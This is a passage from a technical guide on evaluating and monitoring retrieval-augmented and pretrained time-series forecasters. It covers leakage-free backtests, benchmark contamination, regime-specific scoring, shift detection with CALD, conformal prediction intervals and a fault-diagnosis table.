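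The similarity and agreement of the retrieved cases are not safe measures of confidence, because ten close matches from before the closure would all show the same outdated peak. A learned gate can combine several signals. *GNA* (2026) calculates separate weights for each forecast step and each variable, based on how well each case's past fits the query and whether the calendar matches. One of the weighted candidates is the query's last value, repeated. If no case fits, the gate can give more weight to this candidate, which may be reasonable for the next half-hour of demand but not for the next day. This fallback differs from returning to the underlying model's forecast, which enters as a separate term.

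A gate may not close when it should. Cakiroglu and colleagues' retrieval method has a learned gate for each series, but with 12 input steps the method still raised the error by 4.8% on ETTh2 and 3.0% on ETTm2.

They also tried to predict whether retrieval would help. Using two statistics, one for trend and one for how outdated the stored patterns were, they predicted correctly 76% of the time on datasets left out of the fitting. Always choosing the more common answer was correct 69% of the time, and a model with 22 general features was correct only 57% of the time. These predictions are for whole test settings, and predicting whether retrieval will help with a single query is probably harder.

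Another approach is to check what worked earlier in the same series. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) runs a frozen model on alternative views of a series and chooses which views to use with a backtest, which repeats the forecast at earlier dates. This reduced the error by 0.4% to 1.7%, depending on how recent the backtest data were. This selection method was significantly better than picking the single best view or falling back on the unchanged forecast, but not significantly better than a regularised combination, in which a penalty keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

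Systems that read text can also learn to leave a forecast unchanged. *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) trains a language model to revise a pretrained model's forecast, or to keep the original when none of the candidate revisions for a training example improves it. The paper then counts how often the trained model keeps the original, but a high count alone doesn't show that the model revises the right forecasts.

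An engineer can test a confidence signal by splitting past forecasts into groups and calculating w* for each. For example, one group could contain evenings when the retrieved weeks had a similar average demand to the query, and the other the remaining evenings. If the best weights are 0.5 and 0.1, and using them also lowers the error on later dates, the signal is useful. If they are 0.35 and 0.3, the difference is probably noise, and a single weight estimated from all the evenings is more reliable.

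The engineer knows about some changes without any such signal. On the day the factory closes, they can set the weight on earlier cases to 0, then raise it again once there are enough new cases to fit the weight.

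## Testing under shift and monitoring after deployment

The checks recommended so far compare forecasts on past dates. They can miss harm from added context, either because averaging hides it or because the test uses information that was not yet available on those dates.

### A comparison that can show harm

The basic test runs the same frozen model with and without the context and changes nothing else. The moment at which a forecast is made is its origin. For the demand forecast, the engineer can proceed as follows:

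1. Split the record by date. Build the store from the oldest part, choose settings such as the correction weight on the next part, and keep the latest part for the final test.
2. Move through the final part in order and make both forecasts at every origin, as the live system would.
3. Record the difference between their errors each time.
4. Report the average difference, the share of forecasts that the context made worse, and the size of the largest losses.

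Suppose the test covers 100 evenings. The context lowers the error by 20 MW on 90 of them and raises it by 150 MW on the ten that follow a break. The average error falls by 3 MW, so the context looks slightly useful. Separate averages for the two groups show that it fails badly after a break.

Scoring every origin makes the test more likely to include those ten evenings. A single date chosen at random would have a 10% chance of falling on one of them. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) reports that most tests of pretrained forecasters use many series but only one split date for each.

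Cakiroglu and colleagues found that, with 12 input steps, repeating the last complete period lowered the error on ETTh1 by 8.2% on average and was better than the trained forecasters in 92% of paired runs. Each pair had the same forecaster, forecast length and random seed. This control takes so little compute that any test of retrieval can include it.

Forecasts made half an hour apart cover mostly the same outcomes, so thousands of forecasts may represent only a few dozen independent days. Resampling whole days gives a more realistic margin of error. Bishi and colleagues did this for San Diego weekends and found that Chronos-2's error rose 29%, with an interval of 13% to 45%. TimesFM's error rose 8%, with an interval of −2% to 20%, so that rise could be due to chance.

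### Keeping the future out of the test

Leakage means that a test forecast uses information from after its origin. For retrieval, *FreshCast* gives a simple rule. If a stored window ends at time s, its continuation lasts m steps and the forecast origin is t, the search may use the case only if

s + m ≤ t

Suppose the engineer forecasts the whole of 10 June at midnight, as the day begins, and each continuation lasts one day:

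| Window ends | Continuation ends | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June, noon | 9 June, noon | Yes |
| 9 June, 00:00 | 10 June, 00:00 | Yes, just |
| 9 June, noon | 10 June, noon | No |

Half of the last window's continuation is the demand the engineer is trying to forecast. The mistake is easy to overlook because the window itself contains only past readings.

Even a simple control can leak future data into a test. A control that repeats a cycle of L steps is commonly described as forecasting each value with the one L steps before it. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that this works only for the first L steps, because after that the earlier value falls within the forecast period. In a 336-hour forecast of hourly data with a daily cycle, 312 of the values (93%) would be copied from actual future readings. The correct version repeats the last complete day before the forecast begins.

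Overlapping windows like those TS-Memory's search allowed can also cause problems when training a retrieval method. According to *Predict Backbone, Graft Dynamics* (2026), a model trained on them learns to copy instead of learning which cases are useful. The paper's remedy is to block windows close in time to the query during training.

Text used as context can also leak information from after the prediction date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested a model on past forecasting questions with documents from a date-limited web search. It measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with documents free of later information, the same as with no documents, and 0.108 with documents that strongly revealed the outcome. An engineer testing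 a model that uses factory notices should therefore use copies saved at the time, not the results of a search run today. If meter readings were corrected later, the test should use the values available at the time of the prediction.

### Benchmarks the model may have seen

A correct split by date is not enough if the pretrained model saw the test data during training. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the publications of 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. The Australian Electricity Demand dataset, which includes Victoria, was used to train Lag-Llama and Timer and to test Chronos and TimesFM zero-shot. Copies are hard to spot because the same data circulate under different names and sometimes on different scales. One dataset is a subset of the Australian demand data with its values divided by 1,000.

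A model can also learn about a test period from other series. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which the training data contained no metro data. Extending the bus, road and train series into the test period still lowered the error on metro ridership from 439 to 248.

Their own experiment concerned the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500, which was not in the training data. When the data for the seven indices ran through 2020 instead of ending in 2019, the average error up to 1 May fell from about 217 to 190 points. After that, the two versions were equally accurate. A model can therefore look robust to a crash partly because its training data included the same crash in other markets. The size of this effect in large pretrained models is still unknown.

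Contamination also affects the comparison between predictions made with and without context. A model that has memorised the series already predicts it accurately, so context has few errors to correct, and its measured effect may not hold on new data.

A model can forecast a smooth seasonal series well without having seen it, so low error alone doesn't prove contamination. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes the model briefly on the suspect dataset, measures how much the error falls relative to how far the parameters move, and compares the result with that of models that have not seen the data. A large improvement from a small movement suggests earlier exposure. The alarm threshold is high enough to avoid flagging any known clean dataset in the validation data, so the audit can miss contaminated ones. Exposure varies widely between models. According to the documented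 training sources, Chronos was exposed to 19 of 137 datasets and the first Moirai to 132.

As with fitting the correction weight, the surest protection is to use data recorded after the training data of every model in the comparison. If that period contains no break, the engineer can create one. In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue for tests built around realistic events, partly because nobody can check what many models were trained on. To simulate the factory closure, the engineer could subtract 400 MW from every evening peak after a chosen date and rerun the comparison. This would change both the history and the outcomes, whereas the fault benchmark changes only the history.

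### Why the size of a shift doesn't predict the harm

Many monitoring systems measure how far new data differ from old data and raise an alarm when the difference is large. Bishi and colleagues tested three such measures on their nine traffic shifts. The mean difference is the gap between the old and new averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, at any value, between the shares of old and new readings below that value. The Wasserstein-1 distance is how far readings must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

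The table shows the Wasserstein-1 distance and the change in Chronos-2's mean absolute error. The distances are in miles per hour for Los Angeles and the Bay Area and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Weekday to weekend | Peak to off-peak | New sensor locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 4.3, error −2% | 6.8, error −28% | 5.5, error +19% |
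| Bay Area | 4.2, error −51% | 7.4, error −53% | 3.5, error −20% |
| San Diego | 55.1, error +29% | 142.2, error −34% | 92.6, error −26% |

In each dataset, the off-peak shift had the largest distance, yet the error fell. This is partly because the window normalisation described earlier removes changes in level that the distance still includes.

Distance measured on rescaled windows did not predict the harm either, so normalisation is not the whole explanation. Quiet periods are also easier to forecast. Across the nine shifts, distance and change in error had a rank correlation of −0.47, which shrank to almost zero when Bishi and colleagues measured accuracy relative to a historical average. With only nine shifts, neither correlation is precise. Whether a shift counts as harmless also depends on the error measure. In San Diego, Chronos-2's percentage error rose by 63% off-peak because the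 flows were small.

The weekend failure in San Diego came almost entirely from Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. This is probably because the model received only 512 quarter-hours (128 hours) of data, so a forecast made on a Saturday had no earlier Saturday to draw on. Bishi and colleagues tried shorter windows and a method that adapts the model to each window, but neither solved the problem. Using the historical average at weekends lowered the error from 26.1 to 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes. They did not test giving the model an earlier Saturday, either through a longer window or by retrieving one.

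Comparing the pretrained models with the historical average would have revealed the failure that the distances did not, because on those weekends the average became more accurate than both models. That is reason enough to run a simple forecast like this alongside the main one.

### Scoring each regime separately

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three pretrained models on road speeds from sensors on roads prone to congestion. They sorted the forecast periods by the observed speeds. A period counted as free flow if every speed was above 55 mph, as congestion if every speed was below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise.

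For forecasts up to an hour ahead in the Bay Area, Chronos-Bolt had an average error of 3.0 mph. Its error was 1.3 mph in free flow but 11.1 mph in transitions, and drivers and dispatchers need a forecast most when a road is about to slow down. These figures imply that transitions made up less than a fifth of the test, which is why the average doesn't show how large the error in transitions was.

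Sorting periods by their outcomes makes the contrast look sharper, because it puts the surprises in one group. An operator also can't use such groups to know in advance which forecasts to distrust. For the demand forecast, the engineer should use some groups known beforehand, such as weekends, holidays and the first two weeks after a reported change, and others known only afterwards, such as days with record peaks. It is best to define the groups before looking at the results, since one of many groups will look bad by chance.

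### Detecting harmful shifts without labels

All these comparisons need outcomes, and a lender may wait a year for them. *When to Trust a PFN* presents CALD, a test for tabular models that needs no outcomes for the new rows. For the loan model, it would work like this:

1. Set aside some old loans with known outcomes as anchors.
2. Take a batch of new loans and record the model's predictions for them.
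3. Train the last layers of a copy of the model for 50 short steps with two aims: to predict the anchors correctly and to contradict the recorded predictions.
4. Measure the remaining error on the anchors. Raise an alarm if it is lower than in 95% of trial runs that used batches of old loans in place of the new ones.

A low error is the warning sign because the model tends to be less certain about unfamiliar loans, so training it to contradict itself on them does less damage to its predictions for the anchors. On familiar loans the model is confident, and the same training damages those predictions more.

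The tests used TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 on 14 datasets, half of them images or text converted into table columns. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table shows how often CALD raised an alarm:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy, points | Alarms, TabPFN | Alarms, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | | | |
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
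| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables Income | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | −4.5 | 73% | 3% |
| **Harmful** | | | |
| CivilComments (online comments) | −7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | −11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | −12.4 | 100% | 99% |
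| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| PACS (pictures in different styles) | −27.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype (forest types) | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

On average, CALD detected 77% of the harmful batches with TabPFN and 95% with TabICL. It also raised an alarm for 53% of the batches with harmless shifts with TabPFN and 43% with TabICL. The intended false-alarm rate of 5% applies only to batches without any shift. Most of the 15 other detectors in the comparison were worse at balancing detection of harmful shifts against alarms on harmless ones, and several raised an alarm at almost any shift.

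These results may be slightly too favourable because the researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset using examples of the shift, though they report similar average detection with one fixed rate. CALD does not cover concept shift, so the lender can't rely on it to catch the changed payment plan.

An alarm is therefore a reason to collect some recent outcomes, not proof that the model has failed. If accuracy used to be 85%, a random sample of 200 new outcomes is enough to estimate current accuracy to within about 5 points and reveal a 10-point drop. A lender who can't wait a year for outcomes could check early signs, such as payments missed in the first three months.

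### When prediction intervals stop being reliable

Many users need a range as well as a single forecast. A 90% prediction interval should contain the outcome nine times out of ten, and its coverage is the share of outcomes it actually contains. Split conformal prediction, the basic method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025), builds the interval from past errors. With 99 past errors, the engineer takes the 90th smallest in absolute size, then subtracts it from each new forecast to get the lower bound and adds it to get the upper bound.

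A prediction interval based on past errors is reliable if new errors resemble the old ones. Suppose a forecast's errors were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 100 MW, so the 90% interval extended 164 MW on either side of the forecast. A factory then closes, and outdated cases in the model's context raise every forecast by 175 MW. The interval is as wide as before but is now centred 175 MW too high, so its coverage falls from 90% to 46%.

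Coverage can also change when the data stay the same, because a new search rule, another covariate or a different correction weight changes the forecast and its errors. The engineer should recalibrate after each such change, using the final combined forecast's errors on dates that were not used to choose the settings.

Stocker and colleagues describe several ways to handle changing data. One gives recent or relevant errors more weight, and another keeps replacing old errors with new ones. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the permitted miss rate α after each outcome:

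α_new = α_old + γ(0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and a smaller α gives a wider interval. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so the changes cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss. This controls the long-run average miss rate, but coverage can still be poor for weeks at a time.

Widening a prediction interval doesn't help much when the interval has the wrong shape. On a road about to become congested, the speed in an hour may be 65 mph or 15 mph but is unlikely to be 40. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the models put their intervals around the middle. Chronos-Bolt's 90% intervals covered only 54.9% of outcomes in Bay Area transitions, and adaptive widening raised this to 56.1%. Replacing some of the model's simulated outcomes with speeds that had followed similar speeds in the past raised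 coverage to 71.2%, but the intervals were 50% to 80% wider.

*Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Jin, 2026) also uses past cases to set the prediction interval. The method retrieves forecast errors from similar situations, then scales the resulting interval to reach the intended coverage. Stored errors can go out of date, as stored demand data can, so the same age limits should apply.

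The engineer can decide when to recalibrate by tracking coverage over the last 100 forecasts. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) does this for three pretrained models on daily bicycle rentals, and warns that intervals can have the right coverage overall while being unreliable locally. If the 100 forecasts are independent, coverage of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a fall below 84% deserves attention. After a known break, the engineer doesn't need to wait for coverage to fall before recalibrating. A 90% interval from split conformal prediction needs at least nine new errors, which take nine days to collect for a daily peak. Until then, the engineer can widen the interval by the estimated size of the change.

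### From symptom to cause

Once the system is running, the engineer should log the plain, context and final forecasts, along with the retrieved cases, for each prediction. Without these records, it is hard to tell which part failed.

*GNA* shows how such records can locate a fault. When its retrieval method was added to a forecaster trained on ETTh1, error on that dataset fell by 5.5% over the first 96 steps but rose by 16.5% over steps 337 to 720. The researchers then used the known outcomes to calculate the most that the available cases could have reduced the error. With their levels removed, the cases could have cut it by 26%, but at their recorded levels they would barely have helped. The store therefore contained useful shapes at outdated levels.

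Each test below changes one thing and repeats the same forecasts. The test of the weight comes last because the engineer should correct the other faults before refitting it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts with context are mostly too high or mostly too low, and the error grows with the age of the cases | Stale level | Move the same continuations to the query's level. The error falls if the old level was at fault. |
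| The retrieved continuations agree closely, but the outcome lies far outside their range | Repeated neighbours | Forbid overlapping windows and search again. The continuations spread out if they had come from one episode. |
| After a spike, the forecast loses its usual cycle or swings too widely, and it recovers once the spike leaves the window | Contaminated scale | Mark the spike as missing and rerun the forecast. The normal cycle returns at once. |
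| Forecasts are good under the usual price policy and poor when someone sets prices differently | Confounded covariate | Replace the price with an artificial series that follows the suspected confounder but has no effect on sales. Raising its future values should not change the forecast. |
| The final forecast is worse than the plain one, although a smaller correction would have helped | Excessive weight | Recalculate the best weight on recent outcomes. The current weight does harm if it is more than twice as large. |
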